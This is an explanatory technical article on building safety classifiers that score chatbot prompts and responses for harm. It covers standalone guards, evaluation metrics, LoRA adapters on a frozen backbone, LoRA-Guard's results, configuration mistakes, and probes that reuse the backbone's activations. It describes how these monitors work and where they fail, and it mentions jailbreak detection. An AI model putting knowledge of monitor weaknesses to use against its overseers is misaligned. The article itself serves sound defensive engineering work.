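# Safety classifiers built from a frozen language model and small adapters

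## What a safety classifier is and which parts it is built from

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harmfulness so that a chat service can block the text, flag it for review or pass it on. The text may be a user's prompt or the chat model's response. Most safety classifiers run beside the chat model whose prompts and responses they check (the guarded model). In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a practical advantage of this arrangement, which is that the operator can enforce a safety policy without altering the guarded model.

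Websites scored comments and posts automatically long before chatbots became common. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama Guard* that these older tools were a poor fit for chat because they ran on small models, enforced one fixed policy, and did not distinguish between a user's request and an assistant's response. The team, at Meta, built Llama Guard by further training the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 on about 10,500 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard is a standalone classifier, a separate model with its own weights and its own pass over the text, and it set a pattern that many later classifiers follow.

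The pattern is still in use. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a standalone classifier for images and text, with 3 billion parameters and trained on about 54 million samples. The operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and the classifier returns a single number.

### One prompt on its way through a transformer

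Llama Guard, Shieldstral and the chat models they protect are all transformers, and every saving discussed later depends on what a transformer computes and what it can store. A tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "How do I get rid of wasps?", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every token's vector.

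The update has two steps. In the first, called attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. It multiplies the query of "wasps" with the key of every token up to and including "wasps", which gives one number per token, and rescales these numbers into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. The vector for "wasps" now contains information from "get rid of", which matters for judging whether the sentence asks for harm. In the second step, a small network transforms each token's vector separately.

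A layer's activations are the vectors it outputs. For a text of T tokens, each layer's activations form a table with T rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in each vector. In chat models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activations can't depend on later ones. Only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text, and many classifiers compute their score from them.

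The output layer is at the top of the stack. It multiplies the last token's vector by a large matrix, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, to produce one number, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model doesn't need to reprocess earlier tokens when a new one arrives, because attention runs only backwards and the earlier tokens' keys and values stay the same. The software keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, and computes only the new token's pass. A classifier that checks a 320-token response after every 32 tokens processes 1,760 tokens in all if it starts over each time, but only 320 with a cache. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compared the two methods in simulation and found that processing time grew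 almost linearly with response length when the classifier did not reprocess earlier tokens, and much faster when it did. A model with different weights computes different keys and values, so it has to build its own cache.

Some smaller classifiers instead use an encoder, a transformer like Google's BERT that interprets each token using the tokens before and after it and does not generate text. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) treats these classifiers separately from language models that moderate by following instructions, and describes them as fast but limited when the context is complex.

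### Two ways to get a verdict

A transformer's output layer gives probabilities for the next token, but a safety classifier needs scores for categories of harm. One solution is to replace that layer with a new one, called a head. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) does this for Polish with a very simple head. In the smaller of its two models, one linear layer maps the final vector of 768 numbers to five logits, for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. A sigmoid function then converts each logit to a score between 0 and 1. This head has 3,845 parameters, on top of a model with 124 million.

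The other remedy keeps the output layer and has the model generate its verdict as text. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and an instruction, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", it then lists the categories that apply. Each word is a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the operator can use that token's probability as a score instead of the word itself. Shieldstral works the same way with "yes" and "no". If a is the logit of "yes" and b the logit of "no", the score is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

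A one-token verdict is in effect a linear head too, because each logit is the product of the last vector with one row of the output matrix, and Shieldstral's score depends only on the difference a − b. Its weights start from pretraining, while those of a separate classification head start from scratch. With a written verdict, the operator can change the policy by changing the instruction, and some current models also write out their reasons before the label, which makes them slower. A head like Bielik Guard's can predict only the classes in its training data, but it takes very little compute to apply and can score every token as it arrives.

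The Qwen Team built two variants of Qwen3Guard. One writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The other attaches two sets of output layers to the last layer of its language model. The first set scores the prompt at its final token, and the second scores each token of the response while the guarded model is still writing it.

### From a score to a decision

However the score is computed, someone must choose a threshold above which the service acts. Shieldstral and Bielik Guard both use 0.5 by default. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms.

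Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are harmful. At a low threshold, it flags 16 of the harmful prompts and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. At a higher threshold, it flags 12 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | How to compute it | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | flagged harmful prompts ÷ all harmful prompts | 80% | 60% |
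| False positive rate | flagged harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts | 5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | flagged harmful prompts ÷ all flagged prompts | 25% | 71% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 38% | 65% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the true positive rate and the share of harmless prompts let through | 87.5% | 79.7% |

The table omits plain accuracy because it can rank a useless classifier above a useful one. A classifier that flags nothing gets 980 of the 1,000 prompts right, an accuracy of 98%, while the low threshold gets only 947 right. The useless classifier's balanced accuracy is 50%. But balanced accuracy and F1 rank the two thresholds differently. Balanced accuracy weighs the true positive and false positive rates equally, so a drop in the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% barely changes it. F1 depends on the number of false alarms per real catch, which falls from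 about three to less than one half in this example.

F1 and precision also depend on the mix of prompts. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the same classifier at the low threshold flags 400 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones. Its precision is then 94%, and its F1 is 86%, up from 38%. Labelled datasets often have a similar balance. In the one behind Llama Guard, 7,228 of 13,997 prompts are safe. An F1 score from such a set is a poor guide to precision in live traffic. The true and false positive rates transfer better to live traffic, as long as the prompts are of a similar kind.

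In live traffic, harmful prompts may be far rarer than 20 in 1,000. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study, that their share is negligible. If so, nearly all blocked requests are harmless, and the false positive rate largely determines whether a company can practically deploy the classifier. Anthropic's first system of this type refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this rate and the computing cost limited deployment. They tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

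On real user prompts, Bielik Guard's smaller model reached a precision of 77.65% with a false positive rate of 0.63%, while a rival of the same size had 31.55% and 4.70%. These figures imply that both models caught about the same number of harmful prompts, roughly 22 for every 1,000 harmless prompts in the test. Almost the whole gap in precision therefore comes from the extra harmless prompts that the rival flagged.

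Researchers compare classifiers without fixing a threshold by measuring the area under a curve. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an area under this curve equal to the share of harmful prompts, 0.02 in the example, so the measure is more demanding when harmful prompts are rare. Inan and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve to evaluate Llama Guard, but could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service because neither returned probabilities.

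A company would run a classifier only at false positive rates below 1%, which occupy one hundredth of the horizontal axis of an ordinary ROC curve. A classifier could fail badly in that range and lose at most 0.01 of the area under the curve. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore space the false positive rates logarithmically, from 0.1% to 10%, before they calculate the area.

Scores on all of these measures depend on what counts as harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard model that writes its verdict has an F1 of 68.9 on the benchmark ToxicChat if "controversial" counts as unsafe, and 82.8 if it counts as safe. On another benchmark, Aegis, it scores higher when "controversial" counts as unsafe (91.4) than when it counts as safe (76.0). A gap of a few points between two classifiers on one benchmark may therefore reflect how closely each one's policy matches the annotators' more than which model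 is better.

### Backbone, adapter and head

The parts of a classifier with a small trained addition fit on one line:

text → tokens → **backbone** (frozen), with an **adapter** (trained) → activations → **head** (trained) → score → threshold → block, flag or pass on

The backbone is the pretrained language model, whose layers turn text into activations. It contains nearly all the weights, which are "frozen", meaning that training doesn't change them. The adapter is a small set of new parameters that are attached to the backbone and trained. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The head turns the last activations into scores. In a classifier that generates its verdict as text, the model's original output layer serves as the head.

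Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the backbone and produces a complete new model that needs its own storage and its own forward pass. In contrast, a probe leaves the model frozen and uses no adapter. It is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that takes the frozen model's activations as input.

A classifier trained with an adapter does not necessarily run on a shared backbone once deployed. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral with LoRA because it was efficient and did about as well as full fine-tuning. They then merged the resulting models with a general-purpose one into a single set of weights, so operators install Shieldstral as a standalone classifier.

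### The repeated work, and two kinds of sharing

A standalone classifier repeats much of the guarded model's work. To answer the question about the wasps, the guarded model has to resolve what "get rid of" refers to. The classifier has to do the same in its own layers before it can score the question. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) names latency as another drawback, along with the need to collect data and retrain whenever the policy changes.

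The design described here addresses the problem by sharing a backbone, which can mean either of two easily confused arrangements. In the first, the classifier shares a backbone with the model it guards. That model already processes the prompt, so a probe or a few retrained layers can turn its activations into a safety score. This avoids most of the computation that a separate classifier would need. However, it ties the classifier to one chat model and requires access to that model's activations, which a company using the model through an API does not normally have.

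In the other arrangement, several classifiers share a backbone, which may be separate from the guarded model. The streaming Qwen3Guard, for example, has two sets of output layers, one for scoring prompts and one for scoring responses. Both use the last activations of a model that is separate from the chat model. LR-GUARD, the system in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), is a looser example. It attaches two LoRA adapters to one frozen backbone, one to produce the safety decision and the other to write out the reasoning on request.

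When classifiers share a backbone, the operator doesn't need a full copy of the weights for every policy, but the text still has to go through a second backbone in addition to the chat model. An operator can also combine the two arrangements by attaching several classifiers to the chat model itself. How much computation that saves depends on where each adapter attaches, because an adapter that changes the activations of an early layer changes the input of every layer above it.

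## How a low-rank adapter is trained on a frozen model

LoRA usually changes the backbone's activations from the first layer upwards, because most users attach it to weight matrices in every layer. Each layer has four weight matrices for attention. Three turn a token's vector into its query, key and value, and the fourth, the output projection, processes the weighted sum of the values. The small network that follows attention has two or three more. LoRA leaves these matrices unchanged and adds a trainable correction to the output of some of them.

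Before LoRA, researchers trained small networks inserted into frozen language models. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put two of these networks, which they called adapters, into every layer of BERT. Each adapter compresses a vector of d numbers to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. It has 2md + d + m parameters, so a small m keeps the adapter small. On the language benchmark GLUE, these adapters averaged 80.0 points against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while adding only 3.6% as many parameters per task as BERT has.

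Bottleneck adapters slow a model down in live use because the hardware has to run them one after another, between the existing layers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured this delay on GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. For a single text of 128 tokens, the forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 milliseconds with them, depending on the adapter design. The delay was only 2% to 3% when the model processed 32 texts of 512 tokens at once, but a chat service often has to check one short prompt immediately. Hu's team designed LoRA so that engineers could add the correction to the original weights after training and run the model at its original speed.

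### The formula and the parameter count

Take one weight matrix W that multiplies an input vector x. With LoRA, the output becomes

y = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

The input x has k numbers and the output y has d, so W has d rows and k columns. The matrix A, with r rows and k columns, compresses x to r numbers, and B, with d rows and r columns, expands them to d numbers. The rank r is much smaller than d and k. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its columns are all weighted sums of the r columns of B. An adapter of rank 32 can therefore shift a vector of 4,096 numbers in at most 32 independent directions.

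A and B together have r(d + k) parameters, while W has d · k. The table shows both counts for the safety classifier in *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the query and key projections of Llama-3.1-8B at rank 32. The key projection is narrower because, for each token in each layer, this model computes 32 queries but only 8 keys, all of them vectors of 128 numbers.

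| | Shape | Query projection | Key projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (frozen) | d × k | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| A (trained) | r × k | 32 × 4,096 | 32 × 4,096 |
| B (trained) | d × r | 4,096 × 32 | 1,024 × 32 |
| Parameters in W | d · k | 16,777,216 | 4,194,304 |
| Parameters in A and B | r(d + k) | 262,144 | 163,840 |

The two adapters in each layer together have 425,984 parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the adapters have 13,631,488 trainable parameters in total, or about 0.17% of the model's 8 billion. The head adds fewer than 100,000.

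The factor α/r sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues divided by r to avoid retuning other settings whenever they changed the rank. They also found that with Adam, the usual training algorithm, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so they kept α fixed. Elesedy and colleagues set α to 64, which at rank 32 doubles the correction. Dividing by r can weaken adapters of high rank too much. With α at 64, the factor falls from 8 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 128. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a manual page for the widely used adapter library PEFT, therefore describes α/√r as an alternative. This factor falls only from 22.6 to 5.7 over the same range.

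Users also have to choose which matrices to adapt. The query and key projections set the attention weights, while the value projection sets the vectors that those weights multiply. Hu and colleagues compared several choices on GPT-3, each with about 18 million trainable parameters. On a task that turns questions into database queries, adapting the query and value projections gave an accuracy of 73.7%, and adapting the query and key projections gave 71.4%. Both pairs reached 91.3% on MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. MultiNLI is closer to safety classification because it is also a classification task. Its result suggests that LoRA-Guard lost little accuracy by adapting the query and key projections, although Elesedy and colleagues did not test other pairs. Some recent classifiers adapt more of each layer. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh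 and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for Indian languages with rank-16 adapters on both the attention matrices and the small network.

### One training step

Training requires labelled texts and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's score is. Most classifiers with a yes/no label use binary cross-entropy. If p is the score, the loss is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. For example, if the question about getting rid of wasps is labelled harmless, a score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.36, and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3.

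A training step then runs as follows:

1. A batch of texts passes through all layers of the backbone, with the adapters switched on, and through the head. The software keeps the activations that it will need in step 3.
2. The software computes the loss from the scores and the labels.
3. Working from the head down to the lowest adapter, it computes gradients, which state how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly.
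4. Adam uses the gradients to adjust A, B and the head. W stays as it was.

For one adapted matrix, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y, and let s stand for α/r. The software needs three products, where ᵀ marks a vector or matrix with rows and columns swapped:

- gradient for B: s · g(Ax)ᵀ
- gradient for A: s · (Bᵀg)xᵀ
- gradient for the input x, which the layers below need: Wᵀg + s · AᵀBᵀg

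In LoRA, Hu and colleagues filled A with random numbers and B with zeros. Since BA is then zero, the backbone's activations at the start of training are identical to the original model's, and the head begins with useful inputs. The gradient for A contains B, so it is zero at the first step, but the gradient for B contains Ax, which is not zero. The first step therefore changes only B, and A begins to change at the second. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

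A rank-1 example shows the first training step. Let x = (1, 2), A = (0.5, 0.25), B = (0, 0) and s = 2, so that Ax = 1, and let g = (0.4, −0.2). The gradient for B is (0.8, −0.4). Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes B to (−0.08, 0.04) and leaves A unchanged. For the same input, the adapter now adds (−0.16, 0.08) to y, which lowers the loss by about 0.08.

Houlsby and colleagues had earlier initialised their bottleneck adapters so that each one passed its input on almost unchanged. They found that training could fail if the starting values were too far from that.

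### Why memory falls more than computation

Full fine-tuning has to store far more than the weights. It needs a gradient for every parameter, and Adam keeps two running averages for each as well, one of the gradients and one of their squares. LoRA needs these extra numbers only for the adapter and the head. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts this part of the memory at three times the number of adapter parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B with the adapter in the table above and two bytes per number, the sums are:

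| Stored during training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone weights | 16.1 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.03 GB |
| Gradients | 16.1 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 32.1 GB | 0.05 GB |
| Total | 64.2 GB | 16.2 GB |

Many training set-ups use four bytes for each of Adam's averages, which widens the gap. Both methods also need memory for activations, which the table leaves out. This memory grows with the length and number of texts in a batch. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. For the Llama example, the adapter takes up 27 megabytes and a fully fine-tuned copy takes up 16 gigabytes.

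Frozen weights take up almost all the memory that LoRA still needs, and they can be compressed because training never has to make small changes to them. Bramhecha and colleagues stored the 4 billion weights of Gemma-3-4B at four bits each and trained IndicGuard on two T4 graphics cards with 14.5 gigabytes apiece. Full fine-tuning at two bytes per number would need about 32 gigabytes before counting activations, which is more than the two cards hold together.

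The saving in computation is much smaller, because training still has to backpropagate through the frozen layers. An adapter in layer 3 affects the loss only through layers 4 to 32, so computing its gradient requires backpropagating through all of them. For each frozen matrix W in those layers, this includes the third product in the list above, Wᵀg, which takes as much computation as the forward pass through W.

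In full fine-tuning, each matrix W requires three large products per token: Wx in the forward pass, Wᵀg for the layers below, and gxᵀ for the gradient of W itself. LoRA replaces only gxᵀ with much smaller products for A and B, so it can save at most about a third of this work. Hu and colleagues measured a slightly smaller saving on GPT-3, where throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per V100 graphics card and the time per token fell by a quarter. The V100 is now old, but LoRA removes one of the three large products on any hardware.

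Training a classifier requires no backward pass through the backbone if none of the trained parameters are inside it. When Elesedy and colleagues trained only a head, each run fitted easily on one graphics card, but they spread the runs with adapters over eight. Adapters that only read the backbone's activations also avoid that backward pass.

### LoRA-Guard, a classifier inside the chat model

Elesedy and colleagues, at Samsung's research institute in the UK, wanted safety classifiers for phones, where a second language model may not fit into memory. They reasoned that a chat model and its safety classifier must share much of their language ability, so storing it twice is wasteful. Their system uses the chat model's weights for both jobs.

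LoRA-Guard has two paths through the same backbone. On the chat path, the adapters are off and the original output layer predicts the next token. On the guard path, the adapters are on and a new linear head returns one logit for "unsafe" and one for each of 14 categories of harm. The guard path can score a prompt, a response or both together. Switching the adapters off restores the original chat model exactly, so the classifier can't make the chat model's answers worse, whereas fine-tuning the chat model to check its own responses could. Hu and colleagues intended adapters to be merged into the model's weights, but LoRA-Guard can't do this because the chat path needs those weights unchanged.

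The training data came from BeaverTails-30k, a public set of 30,207 pairs of prompts and responses. An older chat model, Alpaca-7B, generated the responses, and crowdworkers marked which of the 14 categories, if any, applied to each pair. A pair with at least one mark counts as harmful. Elesedy and colleagues trained on 24,672 pairs, used 2,514 to choose the best version of the model and tested on 3,021. The set has only 7,774 different prompts, so the same prompt can appear in both the training and test data unless the split keeps all its pairs together.

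The head and the adapters train at the same time on a joint loss:

loss = ½ · (loss for safe/unsafe) + ½ · (average loss over the 14 categories)

Each loss term is a binary cross-entropy, with extra weight on positive examples where they are rare. The separate safe/unsafe output was useful. The 8-billion-parameter version reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.95 on the overall label, but only 0.32 on terrorism and organised crime and 0.24 on misinformation. Part of that difference arises because these categories are rare, which by itself lowers the measure.

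The next table compares this version with others on the BeaverTails test data. Llama Guard 3 is a later model in Meta's series of standalone classifiers. The figures for LoRA-Guard and the head alone are medians of three training runs.

| Classifier | Added parameters | Area under precision-recall curve | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 million | 0.95 | 88% | 15% | 88% |
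| Head alone on Llama-3.1-8B | 57,000 | 0.93 | 91% | 30% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 8 billion | 0.89 | 52% | 3% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 2, fully fine-tuned on BeaverTails | 8 billion | not reported | not reported | 10% | 85% |

LoRA-Guard's 20-point lead in F1 over Llama Guard 3 overstates its advantage. More than half of the test pairs are harmful, so a classifier that flags nearly everything scores well on F1. When Elesedy and colleagues prompted the unmodified 3-billion-parameter chat model to judge whether each pair was harmful, it flagged 99% of both the harmful and the harmless pairs, yet its F1 of 72% still beat Llama Guard 3's. LoRA-Guard was also trained on this dataset's labels, while Llama Guard 3 was not. The fully fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 is a fairer comparison, though its developers split the data differently. It scored 3 points lower on F1 than LoRA-Guard but raised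 fewer false alarms. An adapter of 13.6 million parameters thus performed about as well as 8 billion fully trained ones when both had learned from the same kind of labels. The false positive rates of LoRA-Guard and the fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 are both far above the 1% at which a company might deploy a classifier, and the study does not report how many harmful pairs LoRA-Guard would catch at that rate.

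Without the adapter, a linear head on the frozen model's last activations ranked harmful pairs above harmless ones nearly as well as the full system, with an area under the curve of 0.93 against 0.95. The adapter halved the false positive rate at the default threshold, from 30% to 15%, but also lowered recall from 91% to 88%, so raising the threshold for the head alone would have achieved some of the same reduction. The smaller models benefited slightly more. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the adapter raised the area from 0.91 to 0.94 and cut the false positive rate from 38% to 16%.

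LoRA-Guard did much worse on data from another source. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which contains prompts without responses, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 56% of the harmful prompts and 51% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 79% and 17%. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails has a low bar for labeling something harmful. That would explain the false alarms, but it should also have helped LoRA-Guard catch more harmful prompts, and it caught fewer than Llama Guard 3. The change from prompt-response pairs to prompts alone may have contributed to the poor results.

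The size of this gap is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The share of harmful examples in a test set can be calculated from a classifier's precision, recall and false positive rate. The figures for all three sizes of LoRA-Guard imply a share of about 82%, while those for both sizes of Llama Guard 3 imply about 61%. Either the two groups of classifiers were tested on different sets of examples or some of the reported rates are wrong. If the share was 82%, LoRA-Guard's area of 0.86 is barely above the 0.82 that random guessing would give.

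All the classifiers performed poorly on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. The 8-billion-parameter versions of LoRA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 reached areas under the curve of 0.36 and 0.32, and OpenAI's moderation service reached 0.63.

### What sharing the weights saves

LoRA-Guard saves memory, and the saving can determine whether a phone can run a classifier. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter chat model and Llama Guard 3 of the same size need 32 gigabytes together, while the chat model with LoRA-Guard needs just over 16.

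The adapters do not save computation, because the classifier needs its own pass over the text. They change the queries and keys in the first layer, so every later activation differs between the guard and chat paths. The guard path also can't use the chat model's KV cache, because it holds the unadapted keys. To check a prompt and its response, the system must send the whole text through all 32 layers again, which takes about as much computation per token as running Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 would use more memory than the adapters but need only about an eighth of the computation. Elesedy and colleagues report no measurements of speed or energy use, although both matter on a phone.

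Unlike the adapter, the head leaves the backbone's activations unchanged, so a classifier with only a head could in principle reuse those from the pass that the chat model already makes. On BeaverTails, using the head without the adapter lowered the area under the curve by 0.02.

To use LoRA-Guard, developers need access to the chat model's weights, and they have to retrain the head and adapters if the categories of harm change.

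### Settings that leave parts untrained

A configuration mistake can leave the adapter or the head untrained without stopping the run. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe several such mistakes in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, drawing on their work on detecting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chat model's safety training. They used the PEFT library to train rank-8 LoRA adapters on three models, including Gemma-2-2B and the encoder DeBERTa-v3.

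PEFT locates the matrices to adapt by name, and names differ between models. For example, the query projection is called "q_proj" in Gemma and "query_proj" in DeBERTa. According to Majhi and colleagues, PEFT silently adds no adapters if none of the requested names exists, and training then changes only the head. According to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Peft 0.18.1 crashing when fine-tuning*, PEFT may instead raise an error when no name matches, but not when only some do. The two accounts may refer to different versions of PEFT. Either way, a partly wrong list is harder to notice. If a list for LoRA-Guard matched the query projections but not the key projections, the adapter would have 8.4 million parameters instead of 13.6 million and would still train normally.

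The mistake may not show up in test scores. Without adapters, the head on Llama-3.1-8B still reached an F1 of 85%, compared with 88% for the full system. A developer who had not seen the higher score would have little reason to look for a fault.

The classification head can also fail. Majhi and colleagues found that PEFT keeps a new head frozen at its random starting values unless the configuration sets the task type to sequence classification. The adapters still receive gradients through the random head, so the loss may fall during training and hide the problem. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* also warns that the library won't save a new head unless the developer lists it among the modules to save. If the developer doesn't, reloading the classifier connects the trained adapters to a head with new random weights, and the scores are meaningless.

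The number format caused another failure. DeBERTa's attention produces intermediate values too large for the 16-bit format fp16, so the model gave the same logits for every input. Majhi and colleagues switched to bf16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range, and DeBERTa then reached an F1 of 96.3% on data like its training data.

Developers can catch most of the mistakes in training by comparing the number of trainable parameters that PEFT prints with the formula r(d + k). In Hugging Face's example, with rank 16 on the query and value projections, the library prints 667,493. That number fits a model with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a head with 101 classes, where the adapters have 589,824 parameters and the head has 77,669. A printed count of 589,824 would mean the head was frozen, and a count of 77,669 would mean PEFT had attached no adapters. The count doesn't show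 whether the classifier was saved correctly, so a developer also has to reload the finished classifier and check that it gives the same scores as before.

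## Where the adapter attaches and which computation it reuses

LoRA-Guard processes every text a second time because its adapters sit inside the backbone's layers and change what those layers compute. A classifier can skip the second pass if its trained parts only read the backbone's activations, which the guarded model already computes when it answers a user. But such a classifier has to rely on features that were not trained for detecting harm.

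### Why an adapter inside the layers needs its own pass

An adapter in layer 1, as in LoRA-Guard, changes the input of every layer above it, so even layers without adapters produce keys and values that differ from those in the guarded model's KV cache.

Adapters don't affect the layers below the lowest one. If the adapters in Llama-3.1-8B started at layer 17 of 32, the classifier could take the guarded model's activations after layer 16 and rerun only the upper half. The table shows what this would save, at two operations per weight per token. The 32 layers hold about 7 billion of the model's 8 billion weights. For each token and layer, the cache stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number.

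| | Adapters in all 32 layers | Adapters in layers 17 to 32 | Linear probe on one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone weights | shared | shared | shared |
| Activations reused | none | layers 1 to 16 | all that the probe needs |
| Extra operations per token | 14 billion | 7 billion | about 8,000 |
| Second KV cache per token | 131 kilobytes | 66 kilobytes | none |

A classifier that checks a conversation repeatedly as it grows needs the second cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text each time. With adapters in all layers, that cache takes up about a gigabyte after 8,000 tokens.

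Engineers have looked for ways to reuse the first cache despite the mismatch. *ForkKV* (2026) uses the fact that an adapted matrix produces a sum, xW + xAB, so a server can store the large part, xW, separately from xA, which has only r numbers per token. However, an adapter in one layer changes x in the layers above it, so sharing xW between the backbone and its adapters is only approximate in those layers. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes linear maps that translate the backbone's keys and values into the adapter's. On question answering, the maps did no better than feeding the adapter the mismatched cache directly, and they required an extra matrix multiplication per layer for every reused token. *Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids the mismatch by leaving the adapter off until the cached text ends.

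### Probes and side networks

A linear probe computes its score as σ(w · h + b), where h is an activation vector from the backbone and σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts only w and b. The probe reads the backbone's activations without changing them, so the guarded model's answers stay the same. Probes with hidden layers are still small compared with the backbone. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a probe with 12.6 million parameters ran in under a millisecond alongside an 8-billion-parameter model, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

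A side network also only reads activations, but it has its own layers and can combine what it reads from different depths. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a probe with two side networks. The probe is a logistic regression on one backbone layer, chosen by trying several. The simpler side network places small feed-forward networks beside every backbone layer. Each compresses its input to 32 numbers and expands it again, like Houlsby's adapters, but the result goes to the next side layer and never returns to the backbone. The more complex one, a ladder side network, is a smaller copy of the backbone, with vectors one-sixteenth as wide and half as many attention heads. It receives the backbone's activations at every layer.

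Krishna and colleagues at Apple trained each design separately on four datasets. ToxiGen tests for subtle hate speech, Aegis 2.0 for harmful prompts, and BeaverTails for harmful responses. SummEdits tests for hallucination with document summaries, some of which contradict the document. For comparison, the team trained two other classifiers. The full-size one is a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the same base model and needs a complete second pass through it. The small standalone one has 25 to 51 million parameters and the same dimensions as the ladder network, but no access to the backbone's activations. The table gives areas under the ROC curve.

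| Dataset | Base model | Small standalone | Probe | Bottleneck side layers | Ladder side network | Full-size LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
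| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| SummEdits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
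| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

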